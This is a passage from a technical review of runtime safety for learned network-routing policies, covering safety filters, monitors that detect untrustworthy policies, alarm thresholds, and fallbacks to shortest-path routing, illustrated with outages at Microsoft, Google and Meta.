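With a single model or a coarse search, the filter did worse than no filter, so designers can't assume that adding one is harmless. With ten models, voice traffic suffered even though the filter gives it priority. Bista and colleagues suggest that the larger ensemble made the corrections too cautious.

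The fall in joint compliance from 73.5% to 42.0% seems large for such a small change in the search. In the first pass, neighbouring candidates differ by about 6 percentage points of a class's traffic with 7 values per share, and by 3.5 points with 11. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because the policies were trained separately, each test lasted only 1,000 seconds, and the paper gives no error ranges. The ten-point gain over the unfiltered policy may also be partly due to chance, for the same reasons.

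Another experiment used a standard software library's version of the same learning algorithm, with the filter active only when the trained policy was in use. The filter raised joint compliance from 37.2% to 50.5%, but the researchers' own version reached 63.2% with no filter, so the design of the policy and its training mattered more than the filter.

The experiment only weakly supports Bista and colleagues' conclusion that training on corrected actions is the key to their gains. The filter added 13.3 points to the library version, which had never trained on corrected actions, and 10.3 points to their own version, which had. A clearer test would train their own policy without the filter and then turn the filter on when the policy is in use.

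### What "safe" means in these papers

With the filter, the network broke at least one voice or video limit 26.5% of the time at high load, equivalent to about 16 minutes per hour, compared with 22 minutes without it. During training, the equivalent figures were 26 minutes with the filter and 44 without. An operator who promised customers the limits in the study would still break that promise many times a day.

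Bista and colleagues describe their rule as inspired by control barrier functions, but write, "we do not claim formal invariance under model error". They treat an action as safe if an approximate model predicts that it will meet the limits one second later, allowing for small violations. As a last resort, the rule chooses the least bad action.

Some of the violations may be unavoidable, because during periodic congestion there may be times when no split meets all four limits. Bista and colleagues didn't compute the best possible result, so the unavoidable share is unknown. The finer search reached 81.6% compliance, which suggests that better corrections could have prevented some of the violations. Comparing the policy with the best routing at each moment, as in worst-case testing, would distinguish violations caused by the filter from those caused by a shortage of capacity.

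Dinh and colleagues define an action as safe if no link receives more traffic than it can carry. Their filter met this standard throughout training in the simpler simulator. This is a much stronger result than 73.5%, but the standard is easier to meet because it allows links to be 99% full and doesn't protect voice traffic from delay.

Neither definition accounts for how bad a violation is. A voice delay of 41 milliseconds and one of 400 milliseconds lower the compliance figure equally, although callers would hardly notice the first and would struggle to hold a conversation with the second. Bista's textbook recommends reporting the worst violation and its recovery time as well as the rate. Those two figures would be at least as useful as the average to an operator deciding whether to trust a filter.

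## Detecting when a policy should not be trusted

A monitor determines whether the learned policy should be in control at all, unlike a safety filter, which checks one action at a time. When the monitor detects trouble, it switches the network to a fallback. Engineers call this a Simplex design. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes it as the dominant proposal for using learned policies safely in mobile networks, where decisions have strict time limits. Its appeal is that engineers don't have to verify the neural network, only the fallback and the switching rule, which are both small and predictable. However, the monitor has to start the fallback in time for it to be useful.

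### What a monitor can measure

The earlier policy x = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·b)) shows how the possible signals differ. Here b is the other traffic on the long path. Because b was zero in every training matrix, training never adjusted the weight w.

An input monitor compares current traffic with the training data and can raise an alarm as soon as b rises above zero, before the policy acts. It would raise one even at b = 1, where an even split still gives an MLU of only 0.7.

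A monitor can estimate the policy's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models that differ only in their random starting weights. Suppose five copies of the policy have w = −0.1, 0.05, 0.18, 0.3 and 0.5. At b = 0 they all choose x = 0.5, but at b = 6 their choices range from 0.35 to 0.95, which shows that training did not determine the answer. If the policies did not receive b as an input, however, all five would still choose 0.5, and the monitor would not detect the overload.

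Disagreement can also be harmless. If demand is 8 Gb/s, one policy might send everything over the short path and another everything over the long path, yet both give an MLU of 0.8. A monitor can avoid this false alarm by comparing value functions instead. A value function is a model, often trained alongside the policy, that predicts the total future reward from the current state. Disagreement among several value functions suggests that training did not cover the situation. It is a more informative signal than low predicted value alone, because heavy traffic lowers the reward of even the best routing.

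Finally, a monitor can measure outcomes such as packet loss, delay or MLU. This needs no theory about the neural network, but the alarm comes only after performance has begun to degrade.

| Signal | Earliest alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Before the policy acts | Bad decisions on familiar traffic |
| Disagreement among policies | Before the action takes effect | Mistakes that all the policies share |
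| Disagreement among value functions | Before the action takes effect | Results that all the functions overestimate |
| Measured outcome | After performance has fallen | Faults that do no harm until traffic grows |

As in worst-case testing, the monitor should compare the outcome with the best possible routing. A conventional solver can compute that routing after each interval, even if it is too slow to control the network.

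Successive measurements also resemble each other, which makes chance variation look like a trend. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies this problem for policies that no longer learn and shows that their rewards are correlated over time. Suppose neighbouring five-minute readings of MLU have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily as readings get further apart in time. The standard deviation of an hourly average is then nearly three times what it would be if the readings were independent. An operator who sets the alarm threshold with the formula for independent readings would get far too many false alarms.

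### Correct inputs and familiar inputs

All these signals depend on measurements, which can be wrong. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports on every major outage in a large cloud WAN from 2019 to 2024 and finds that incorrect controller inputs caused more than a third of the outages. In one case, new software omitted about a third of the network's capacity from the topology. The conventional controller computed the best routing for this smaller network, which led to congestion.

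The CrossCheck system combines the traffic matrix with the routers' forwarding tables to calculate the load on every link, then compares the results with byte counters on the routers. In the two-path example, a matrix showing 12 Gb/s and an even split should put 6 Gb/s on each path. If the counters show 3 Gb/s on each, the matrix is probably wrong. CrossCheck can tell a wrong matrix from faulty counters because faulty counters usually affect a few neighbouring links, whereas a wrong matrix causes mismatches along whole paths.

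Krentsel and colleagues set the thresholds from two weeks of normal operation. A link passes if the two loads differ by less than about 5.6%, and CrossCheck accepts the matrix if more than 71.4% of links pass. They then ran it in shadow mode on the production WAN for four weeks, where it received live data but could not affect the network. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known fault, a bug that doubled every demand in a copy of the database for most of three days. Existing checks had missed the bug. CrossCheck could still average about one false alarm every nine days, because a four-week trial is too short to rule that out.

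This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it concerns whether inputs are correct, not whether a learned policy can handle them. For example, if night traffic is half the evening peak, doubled night traffic may look like an ordinary evening, so a monitor that checks whether inputs are familiar could miss the bug. Correct inputs can also look wrong, as when a disaster disables many routers. Krentsel and colleagues report that operators' fixed checks for unlikely values sometimes reject valid data for this reason.

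### Three signals tested on video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) make the most direct comparison of input, policy and value monitoring in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested the three methods on video streaming, not routing. A video player downloads a film in chunks of about four seconds and chooses one of six quality levels for each. If it chooses too high a level, the video stops while the next chunk loads. The learned policy, Pensieve, was trained by reinforcement learning, and the fallback was a simple rule that chooses the quality based on how much video has already been downloaded.

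To detect unfamiliar inputs, the player used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data and classifies anything outside it as unfamiliar. At each step, the player calculated the mean and standard deviation of the last ten download speeds. It gave the classifier the latest five pairs of these figures for recorded networks, or 30 pairs for synthetic ones. After three unfamiliar results in a row, the player switched to the fallback.

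The first ensemble measured policy disagreement using five copies of Pensieve, each trained from different random starting weights. Each copy outputs a probability for every quality level. The program measured how far each set of probabilities was from the average, discarded the two furthest, and added up the distances of the other three. The second ensemble consisted of five value functions trained for the same policy, whose predictions were combined in a similar way. In both cases, the player switched away from Pensieve if the measure's variation over the last five steps was too high several times in a row.

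A more sensitive monitor detects more problems but also switches away from the learned policy more often when nothing is wrong. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for both ensembles until each performed as well as the input monitor on the training network, so all three gave up the same amount of performance there.

The data came from two recorded mobile networks, one in Norway and one in Belgium, and four synthetic ones, whose speeds came from different probability distributions. When the training and test data came from the same source, Pensieve beat the fallback on all six. Adding any of the monitors for protection lowered Pensieve's performance, but it still beat the fallback.

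In tests of all 30 combinations of different training and test networks, Pensieve without a monitor usually did worse than the fallback, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random. All three monitors improved its mean, median and worst results, but by very different amounts.

| Monitor | Training time | Time per decision | Results on unfamiliar networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | Best mean and best worst case |
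| Five policies | About 8 hours per policy | 3 ms | Mean worse than random choice |
| Five value functions | About 4 hours per function | 4 ms | Highest single result |

Policy disagreement had a slightly higher median than the other two signals, so its poor mean must come from a minority of very poor results. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five policies had learned different but equally good strategies and so disagreed even on familiar networks. The two policies that send 8 Gb/s over different paths would disagree in the same way. Matching the input monitor's performance on familiar networks required a high disagreement threshold, so the signal missed real problems.

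The comparison may favour the input monitor a little. Its designers gave it a longer window on synthetic data after finding that it needed one, while both ensembles always used five steps. The 30 combinations also cover a narrower range of conditions than their number suggests. Only two test a change from one recorded network to another. Two of the four synthetic networks have exponential distributions, since a gamma distribution with shape 1 is exponential, and differ only in average speed.

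The timing would not suit traffic engineering either. Three alarms in a row take about 12 seconds in video streaming, but up to 15 minutes for a controller that acts every five minutes. The input monitor's five pairs cover the last 14 download speeds, or about a minute of video. Fourteen five-minute intervals would cover 70 minutes, so a sudden change in traffic would at first make up only a small part of the monitor's data.

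### Evidence closer to routing

There seems to be no comparable published test of these three signals on routing. The input monitor would be the hardest to transfer, because the video classifier received only 10 or 60 numbers, whereas DOTE on GEANT has 6,072 inputs. A designer could summarise the traffic, for example by its total and the sizes of its largest demands, but a summary can miss a dangerous change. This one would stay the same if two large demands swapped places.

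Research on queue control has used a simpler signal, queue length. In *RL-QN*, Liu, Xie and Modiano (2020) use a learned policy while queue lengths are within a fixed range and a known stable method outside it. They prove that, with a suitable range, the average queue length can come arbitrarily close to the minimum possible, and they tested the method in simulations that included routing.

Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, explain why such a limit matters for a policy that learns on a live network. When queues grow longer than any in its training, the neural network tends to choose badly. Its bad choices lengthen the queues, which takes the policy even further from the conditions it was trained on. A simulator can break the cycle by emptying the queues, but a live network usually can't.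 In their design, a stable conventional method takes over outside the permitted range. One candidate is backpressure routing, which sends packets towards less congested neighbours.

Wigmore and colleagues prove that the average queue length stays finite. This rules out endless growth but sets no useful limit, because the average could still be a million packets. The rule also needs queue measurements far more often than every five minutes.

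Another approach is to detect a change in traffic regime. In the server experiments described earlier, Hamadanian and colleagues tried a general-purpose detector that learns to predict the system's next state and reports a change when its predictions keep failing. With its default settings, it reported so many changes that it created hundreds of models. Even after tuning, it failed on two production workloads. The first changed smoothly, and its ordinary variation was too large for the detector. The second changed abruptly but too often for the detector, which needs each workload to last for a minimum time.

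A much simpler detector worked better. It grouped workloads by features that Hamadanian and colleagues chose from their knowledge of the system, such as the rate of incoming requests. They trained a separate policy for each group and found that performance did not suffer even if the detector chose the wrong group 10% of the time. That tolerance applies when the detector chooses between trained policies and a fallback is available. A monitor that decides when to start the fallback has less room for error.

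### False alarms and late alarms

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about three false alarms a day, or about 1,050 a year. At the earlier rate of one dangerous interval in 10,000, only about ten intervals a year are dangerous. Even if the monitor catches all ten, 99% of its alarms are false, and engineers will soon ignore them. Krentsel and colleagues also consider a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable.

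Requiring several alarms in a row removes most false alarms if they occur independently. But false alarms in networks often persist, because a broken counter or a public holiday can affect many consecutive intervals. The table compares independent false alarms with ones that have an 80% chance of continuing into the next interval. In both cases, 1% of normal intervals produce a false alarm.

| Alarms required in a row | False switches, independent errors | False switches, lasting errors | Longest delay if the monitor detects every bad interval |
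|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3 a day | 4 a week | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 1 in 5 weeks | 3 a week | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in nearly 10 years | 2.6 a week | 15 minutes |
| 6 | Practically none | 1.3 a week | 30 minutes |

When errors persist, requiring three alarms in a row prevents only about a third of the false switches, and real trouble can still continue for up to 15 minutes. The delay is longer if the monitor sometimes misses trouble. If it detects each bad interval with 80% probability, independently of the others, three alarms in a row take 4.8 checks on average, or about 24 minutes.

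An operator can reduce the delay by checking more often, but checks a few seconds apart are more likely to share an error. Requiring two different kinds of evidence, such as unfamiliar traffic and rising packet loss, may be better. Severe overloads could still trigger the fallback at once.

### Predicting the violation directly

A policy can route unfamiliar traffic well. In DOTE's noise test, Perry and colleagues changed every demand on GEANT by up to 35%. The median result was 0.01% above the optimum, although the worst cases were much further from it. A monitor that rejected every altered matrix would have discarded a nearly optimal routing at least half the time. Demands that are familiar individually can also be dangerous in a new combination, as in the earlier example where both sites sent 1.5 units at once.

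*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned policy can remain safe in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers trained a small neural network to keep a pole upright on a cart, a standard control problem, and then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the network kept the pole within the permitted 12 degrees. It coped well with different masses but less well with stronger gravity.

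They therefore propose predicting violations directly. Their monitor, which they tested on simulated cars, works as follows:

1. A neural network uses the last five states to predict the car's next five positions.
2. The monitor calculates the safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required distance.
3. It compares this margin with an allowance for error, based on how much recent predictions overestimated the margin.
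4. If the margin is smaller than the allowance, it raises an alarm.

The allowance aims to cover 90% of errors. The monitor adjusts a target δ, which is the share of past errors that the allowance may leave uncovered:

new δ = δ + 0.005 · (0.1 − e)

where e is 1 if the allowance was too small for the latest error and 0 if it was large enough. Each failure lowers δ by 0.0045 and so makes the monitor more cautious. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one failure. This method, called adaptive conformal prediction, reaches 90% coverage in the long run however the data change.

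In a network, the margin could be 1 minus the maximum link utilization (MLU). If the forecast MLU is 0.85, the margin is 0.15. The policy would continue with an allowance of 0.1, but an allowance of 0.2 would raise an alarm because it exceeds the margin.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a model car that had lost five of its 21 distance sensors, and on a race car that drove among five other vehicles after training with only one. The table gives the share of violations the monitor predicted, the share of its alarms that were correct, and how many steps ahead it warned on average, up to a maximum of five.

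| Test | Monitor | Violations predicted | Correct alarms | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing sensors | Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 steps |
| Missing sensors | With allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 steps |
| Missing sensors | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 steps |
| More vehicles | Prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 steps |
| More vehicles | With allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 steps |
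| More vehicles | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 steps |

The monitor caught 94% of violations only after the prediction model had trained on data from the car with missing sensors. On a first encounter with this fault, it would catch 56%. In the test with more vehicles, the allowance alone was enough to catch nearly all violations, but almost half the alarms were false.

The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful, because with these settings it ensures coverage within one percentage point of 90% only after about 18,000 steps, or 63 days of five-minute decisions. Even then, it limits only the average failure rate, so failures could be concentrated in busy evenings. The monitor also assumes exact knowledge of the cars' positions, but a network's future demand is less certain, and no forecast based on past traffic can reliably predict a sudden burst.

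An operator can check link loads more simply, without a learned model. Enero calculates the maximum link utilization (MLU) before any traffic moves and returns to its starting routing if the policy fails to lower it. Almasan and colleagues designed Enero to accept any starting routing, so the comparison need not be with OSPF. An operator could combine this check with an input monitor by requiring a larger reduction in MLU when traffic is unfamiliar, instead of immediately switching to the starting routing.

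### Returning to the learned policy

After a switch to the fallback, the monitor measures only the fallback's performance. In the earlier case with 6 Gb/s of other traffic on the long path, the policy's MLU is 1.2 and a conventional solver's is 0.9. If the monitor switches to the solver but restores the policy whenever the MLU is below 1, the overload returns. The network then alternates between the two, with an overload in every second interval and 3 Gb/s of traffic changing path at each switch.

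The usual way to prevent rapid switching around a single threshold is hysteresis, which leaves a gap between the threshold for leaving the policy and the one for returning to it. In Hamadanian and colleagues' server experiments, for example, these thresholds were 50 and three requests. But the policy may still be unable to handle the workload when the queue is empty, because an empty queue shows only that the backlog has gone.

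The same weakness appears in the two-path example. With the solver in control, the MLU is (12 + b)/20, so a return threshold of 0.85 restores the policy once b falls below 5. The policy's own MLU would then be (6 + b)/10, or nearly 1.1, and the switching would start again. A threshold of 0.8 would work, because it restores the policy only once b is below 4. But the operator must know how the policy would perform to choose the right threshold.

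The controller can run a disabled policy in shadow to calculate the maximum link utilization (MLU) it would have produced. In each five-minute interval, the policy receives the current traffic matrix and proposes a split, and the controller computes the resulting MLU without changing the routers. The monitor could then restore the policy after, for example, 12 consecutive intervals in which its proposed split would have kept the MLU below 0.85. This rule provides an hour of evidence about the policy itself, and waiting that long usually does less harm than another overload.

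Shadow running works less well for policies that use link loads or delays as inputs. While the fallback is in control, those measurements reflect its routing, which may differ from anything in the policy's training. An input monitor could then keep reporting unfamiliar conditions, and the policy would never regain control. The program would also have to estimate delay and packet loss under the proposed split, because they have no exact formula.

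An operator can limit the damage from a poor return rule by capping how many times the controller switches between the learned policy and the fallback. After a third switch in one day, for example, the controller could stay on the fallback until an engineer has found the cause.

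## Falling back to shortest-path routing

When a monitor raises an alarm, the network has to stop taking new routes from the policy. The mildest fallback keeps the current routes in place, and the most drastic routes all traffic with the static protocol. Operators have described using both on live networks, but only with conventional controllers. A learned policy would depend on the same routers, link weights and spare capacity, so it would have most of the same problems.

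### Four ways to fall back

The table lists the options from mildest to most drastic.

| Fallback | What must still work | Failure it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last good routes | The routers | The controller crashes or loses contact with the routers | Demand or topology changes |
| Move traffic to surviving paths | The routers and at least one path per pair of sites | A link fails | The surviving paths may already be full |
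| Use a conventional optimiser | Measurement, computing and route programming | The policy fails but the rest of the controller is healthy | Wrong inputs mislead the optimiser too |
| Withdraw the controller's routes | The static protocol and its link weights | The controller programs wrong routes, or nobody understands the fault | Shortest paths ignore load |

Routers can keep old routes or move traffic to surviving paths without help from the controller. Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues describe how this works on Microsoft's WAN in *Decentralized cloud wide-area network traffic engineering with BLASTSHIELD*. A software agent on each router keeps the last routes it received if it loses contact with the controller. The agent also tests each path continuously and, when one fails, moves its traffic to the others by the same proportional rule as DOTE. If all the paths fail, the agent removes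 the route, and packets follow the static protocol.

A conventional optimiser is the obvious choice when only the neural network is at fault, because measurement and route programming still work. But an exact solver can take minutes on a large WAN, so the routers would need other routes in the meantime. The most recent routes may have caused the alarm, so the controller has to store an older set that kept link loads low when it was in use.

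Withdrawing the controller's routes is the simplest option because the routers already hold a second set, which the static protocol keeps up to date. The controller's routes take precedence, but once they are withdrawn, packets follow the shortest paths.

The static protocol can still perform worse than a faulty policy. At 12 Gb/s, a policy that chooses x = 0.9 in the two-path example produces an MLU of 1.08, compared with 1.2 on the shortest path. Before switching, the controller can calculate the MLU under each available fallback and choose the fallback with the lowest value, if it still has a correct traffic matrix.

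### How old routes become dangerous

Old routes fail in the same way as a policy that always keeps x = 0.5. That split is still best if demand from A to B rises from 12 to 16 Gb/s, but it overloads the long path if 5 Gb/s of other traffic appears there. Old routes can therefore work better after a general rise in traffic than after a change in where the traffic goes.

Failed links are a more abrupt danger. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei et al., 2016), a study of 103 internal reports on network failures at Google, recommends keeping old routes when engineers can repair the controller before the next hardware failure. About 80% of the failures in the study lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. On B4, Google's WAN between data centres, a connection between two sites appeared or disappeared about seven times a day in late 2012. If such changes came at random, the chance of at least one would be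 roughly 5% during a 10-minute repair and 38% during a 100-minute one.

Old routes can also cause congestion when a network gains capacity. *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN* (Krentsel, Saran and colleagues, 2024) describes such an incident on B4. A configuration error cut off part of the separate network that connects the controllers to the routers, so the routers kept their old routes. Meanwhile, unrelated maintenance was returning links to service, but the old routes did not use them, and severe congestion lasted until engineers found and fixed the error.

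### What shortest paths can carry

In the two-path example, shortest-path routing loses a sixth of the traffic when demand is 12 Gb/s and senders do not slow down. The loss grows quickly with demand.

| Demand | MLU with the best split | MLU on the shortest path | Traffic lost on the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gb/s | 0.40 | 0.8 | none |
| 12 Gb/s | 0.60 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 16 Gb/s | 0.80 | 1.6 | 38% |
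| 19 Gb/s | 0.95 | 1.9 | 47% |

An operator that relied on the static protocol would have to add capacity before demand reached 10 Gb/s. With a good controller, the operator can wait until demand is close to 20 Gb/s. This saves money, but the fallback can still carry only 10 Gb/s, so the longer a better controller lets the operator wait, the more traffic the fallback will be unable to carry if the controller fails.

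Production networks do run this full. Jain, Kumar and colleagues reported in *B4* (2013) that WAN links usually average 30% to 40% of capacity, while links in B4, Google's WAN, averaged 70% and many ran at nearly 100%. LinkedIn's controller uses up to 95% of total capacity on the network between its data centres, according to *Software Defined Backbone* (Kumar and Abdul, 2025). That network also falls back to shortest paths if the controller fails.

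Average throughput understates the harm that falling back to shortest-path routing can do. In a comparison based on a day of production traffic, traffic engineering raised B4's throughput by only 14% over shortest-path routing, but Jain and colleagues explain that the main benefit comes during failures and peaks. They give the example of a large data copy that runs for eight hours a week and needs half the capacity of the shortest path. Moving it to another route barely changes average utilisation, but halves the capacity the company has to build. If other traffic needs the other half and the company builds only the smaller link, a fallback during the copy would send that link twice what it can carry, while a fallback during the other 160 hours of the week would cause no loss.

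### The SWAN outage

Microsoft's SWAN controller once fell back to shortest paths across the whole network by accident. Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe three faults that combined to cause a global outage:

1. A web request failed partway through and triggered a bug in the controller, which removed all its routes from the WAN's routers. Traffic moved to the shortest paths.
2. Two links had wrong weights. The error had done no harm while the controller's routes were in place, because those routes took precedence. Now the two links became part of many shortest paths and attracted more traffic than they could carry.
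3. An automatic process could have restored the controller's routes in three minutes. But a second bug made the controller treat the recovering routers as if they were under maintenance, so it held back their routes.

The delay then made the congestion worse. Some of Microsoft's internal programs automatically moved their traffic to a higher priority class, where it competed with more important traffic.

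A wrong weight can make the loss in the two-path example much worse. Suppose an old 2 Gb/s link also joins A and B, and someone has mistakenly given it the lowest weight. The controller sets the path shares itself and never uses the link, so the mistake has no effect while the controller's routes are in place. When those routes disappear, all 12 Gb/s moves to the old link. The network then loses five sixths of the traffic instead of one sixth, while 20 Gb/s of capacity on the other two paths goes unused.

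The SWAN controller used conventional optimisation rather than a learned policy, and an ordinary software bug started the outage. The lesson still applies to learned policies because the other two faults would have done the same damage whatever had removed the routes. If SWAN had used a learned policy and a monitor had correctly withdrawn its routes, the traffic would have moved to the same two links.

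Krishnaswamy and colleagues conclude that this kind of fallback is acceptable at a small scale but not "as a network-wide replacement". They also point out that switching to a standby copy of the controller would have been a milder option. The standbys had accurate information about the network and could have routed the traffic correctly, but only the faulty leader controlled the routers.

### BLASTSHIELD: a controller for each slice

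Microsoft began replacing SWAN with BLASTSHIELD in 2020. BLASTSHIELD divides the WAN into slices, and each router belongs to exactly one. Each slice's controller computes routes for the whole network every three minutes but programs only the routers in its own slice. The controllers do not communicate with each other, and access rules on the routers block commands from any other slice's controller.

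The design is meant to reduce the blast radius, which Krishnaswamy and colleagues define as the fraction of customer traffic at risk when one controller fails. Customer traffic, or tier 0, makes up half of all traffic, and the rest can tolerate more loss.

Suppose a packet has to cross three slices and the controller of the second has withdrawn its routes. The first controller's routes take the packet to the border as usual. From there, it follows the static protocol's shortest path to its destination. The failure can still affect other slices, because this traffic may congest links that their controllers had reserved for other traffic. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call this effect the blast ripple and draw the slice boundaries so that little traffic crosses them.

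Independent controllers can also create loops. If two controllers have slightly different maps of the network, each might send the same packet into the other's slice. To prevent this, an offline program lists which crossings between slices are allowed for each destination. For example, traffic bound for slice 4 may pass from slice 3 to slice 2 but never from 2 to 3. Every controller follows the same list, so no combination of their routes can form a loop between slices.

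Krishnaswamy and colleagues measured the benefit in a simulator, using real demands, topology and routes from July 2021. In each test, the controller of the largest slice removed all its routes. With a single slice, this reproduces the first step of the SWAN outage.

| | One slice | Ten slices |
|---|---|---|
| Customer traffic lost when the largest slice fails | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Other traffic lost when the largest slice fails | 18.1% | 5.7% |
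| Demand the controllers cannot place, in the worst of 20 cases with failed links | 0.27% | 0.42% |

Slicing cut the loss of customer traffic by about 60%, but the ban on some crossings left slightly more demand without a path. The size of the slices mattered more than their number. Dividing the network into two, three or four slices brought little improvement because one slice was still very large. The main gains came when the designers split up Europe and North America.

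The 60% figure comes from simulation, although the system itself carries most of the traffic on Microsoft's backbone. The remaining loss is also large compared with the company's target of delivering 99.999% of customer traffic, averaged over a day. If traffic is steady, the 9.5% loss with one slice uses up the day's allowance for lost traffic in about 9 seconds, and the 3.9% loss with ten slices does so in about 22 seconds. Even a three-minute recovery would use about 20 times the allowance with one slice and about eight times with ten.

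The operational evidence is less precise but encouraging. Krishnaswamy and colleagues report that in two years of operation, failures in newly introduced slices never had a global impact. Engineers also release new software one slice at a time. If a controller passes every automatic check but still programs bad routes, engineers pause it and restore the last good set.

Slices would protect less well against a learned policy's typical failure, because they work best when faults are independent, such as a bug in one controller's new software. Every BLASTSHIELD controller receives data on the whole network's traffic. If all ten ran the same neural network, one unfamiliar traffic matrix could make them all choose poor routes in the same three minutes, and the fallback would again be network-wide. Microsoft gives its controllers different configurations so that an unknown bug is less likely to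 affect them all. An operator with a learned policy could go further and keep conventional optimisers in some of the slices.

### Express Backbone: eight parallel planes

Meta's Express Backbone, which connects its data centres, consists of eight parallel networks called planes. Each plane connects all the regions and has its own controller. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has adapted the backbone to rapid growth in traffic, much of it from AI.

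Falling back is less disruptive with planes than with slices. When a slice's controller fails, the traffic stays in the same region and moves to the shortest paths, whereas when a plane fails, operators can move its traffic to the other seven planes, whose controllers still route according to load. If the planes are equally loaded, each of the seven receives 14% more traffic, so they have enough capacity as long as no plane was more than 87.5% full before the failure.

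The original design divided traffic equally among the planes, which wastes capacity when one is weaker. Iqbal and colleagues give an example in which seven planes can carry 5 Tb/s each and the eighth only 3 Tb/s. An equal division overloads the eighth plane once total traffic exceeds 24 Tb/s, although the planes could together carry 38 Tb/s. Taking the weak plane out of service raises the limit to 35 Tb/s.

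Meta's newer system gives each plane a weight based on its current capacity and the demand. Before it installs new weights, it simulates their effect and withholds them if high-priority traffic might not fit. Each set of weights also has an expiry time. If the controllers repeatedly fail to produce safe weights, the old ones expire and the network goes back to dividing traffic equally among the planes. This keeps old settings from staying in place indefinitely the way they did in the B4 incident with the unused links.

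This fallback also carries less traffic than the controller, but the shortfall is small. In the example, dividing 30 Tb/s equally sends 3.75 Tb/s to each plane, and the weak plane drops 0.75 Tb/s, or 2.5% of the total. The two-path network loses far more because its fallback leaves one path unused.

Meta handles failed links separately. Facebook's *Building Express Backbone* explains that software on the routers redirects traffic at once, which gives the central controller time to compute a better routing. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes the same combination of router software and a central controller. Iqbal and colleagues reject having the routers use the next-shortest path, as most commercial equipment does, because the shortest paths are often congested while longer ones have room.

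Meta's controller computes a backup path for every link in advance, taking current traffic into account, and sends the paths to the routers so they don't have to wait for a new calculation when a link fails. Before Meta introduced this method in 2024, traffic took up to 18 seconds to recover when a group of parallel links failed completely, and 15 to 90 seconds when only some links in the group failed. It now recovers in 3 to 5 seconds or less. More than 1,000 failures a day trigger the backup paths, so this fallback has a far longer record on a live network than any network-wide switch to shortest paths.

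The method does not guarantee enough capacity. Iqbal and colleagues call it best-effort protection, mainly for high-priority traffic, and accept that routers may drop other traffic on a crowded backup path. Spare capacity has also become scarcer, because demand has grown faster than Meta can expand its network. Between June 2021 and July 2022, there was a tenfold rise in cases where one more major failure could have caused the loss of high-priority traffic.

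### B4's big red button

Google planned for a fallback from the start. It first ran B4 with standard shortest-path routing and later added traffic engineering as a separate layer. The switches keep the two kinds of route in different tables, and the traffic engineering table takes precedence. Operators can disable the traffic engineering controller with a "big red button", which Jain and colleagues describe as invaluable. LinkedIn's network also has such a button.

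In a test between two sites, switching traffic engineering off and on again caused no packet loss, whereas the failure of one type of switch interrupted traffic for 3.3 seconds. The test shows that changing the tables is harmless in itself. It provides little evidence about congestion, because traffic between two sites may fit on the shortest path even when the whole network's traffic would not.

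Operators used the button during a large outage that began while they were moving half of the switching equipment at B4's biggest site. Someone gave a new switch the same ID as an existing one. The two switches sent out contradictory maps of the network, and the resulting flood of routing messages filled queues with more than 400 MB of data. The short messages that confirm a link is working arrived too late, so switches marked working links as dead. Traffic continued to flow through the site on the controller's existing routes because the switches had kept them, but the controller couldn't create new ones.

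Operators restarted the site's control servers, but a hidden bug prevented recovery under the heavy load. The network recovered only after they moved all traffic away from the site, disabled traffic engineering and restarted the control software from scratch.

In this outage, the shortest-path protocol was among the first to fail, while the controller's old routes still worked. Pressing the button at the start might have further disrupted traffic through that site. Operators therefore need to check that the shortest-path protocol is healthy before they rely on it.

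Google can also move traffic from B4 to B2, its other WAN, which carries traffic to and from users. Govindan and colleagues describe two incidents in which this overloaded B2. In one, the switch was justified because a large B4 router had stopped delivering traffic. In the other, B4 was working, but a bug made some addresses appear to belong to two data centres at once. The control software treated this as a failure of all of B4 and moved the traffic of several cities to B2, which dropped packets. A false alarm from a learned policy's monitor could cause the same kind of overload.

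Krentsel and colleagues examined B4's 41 largest outages over four years and traced 52% of them, or about five a year, at least partly to the control system. Not all of those five would have required a fallback.

They conclude that the backup protocol is part of the problem, because operators have to configure and test two control systems that weren't designed to work together. They cite the wrong weights in the SWAN outage as an example. They propose running a conventional controller inside every router instead, so that routers no longer depend on outside servers or the old protocols. They acknowledge that it will probably take years of use to show whether this reduces outages. A learned policy would still need a fallback, since a neural network can choose bad routes wherever it runs.

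### What a usable fallback needs

An operator has to plan spare capacity for the routes that the fallback will use, not the controller's routes. Microsoft keeps 15% of its capacity free for bursts and for inconsistencies between slice controllers. In the two-path example, keeping 15% free would limit total traffic to 17 Gb/s, but shortest-path routing can carry only 10 Gb/s. Meta's planners calculate the largest flow that a site could still send after the worst failure, which also assumes good routing. If three paths of 10 Gb/s join two sites and one fails, the other two can carry 20 Gb/s, but a static protocol that uses only the shortest path carries 10 Gb/s.

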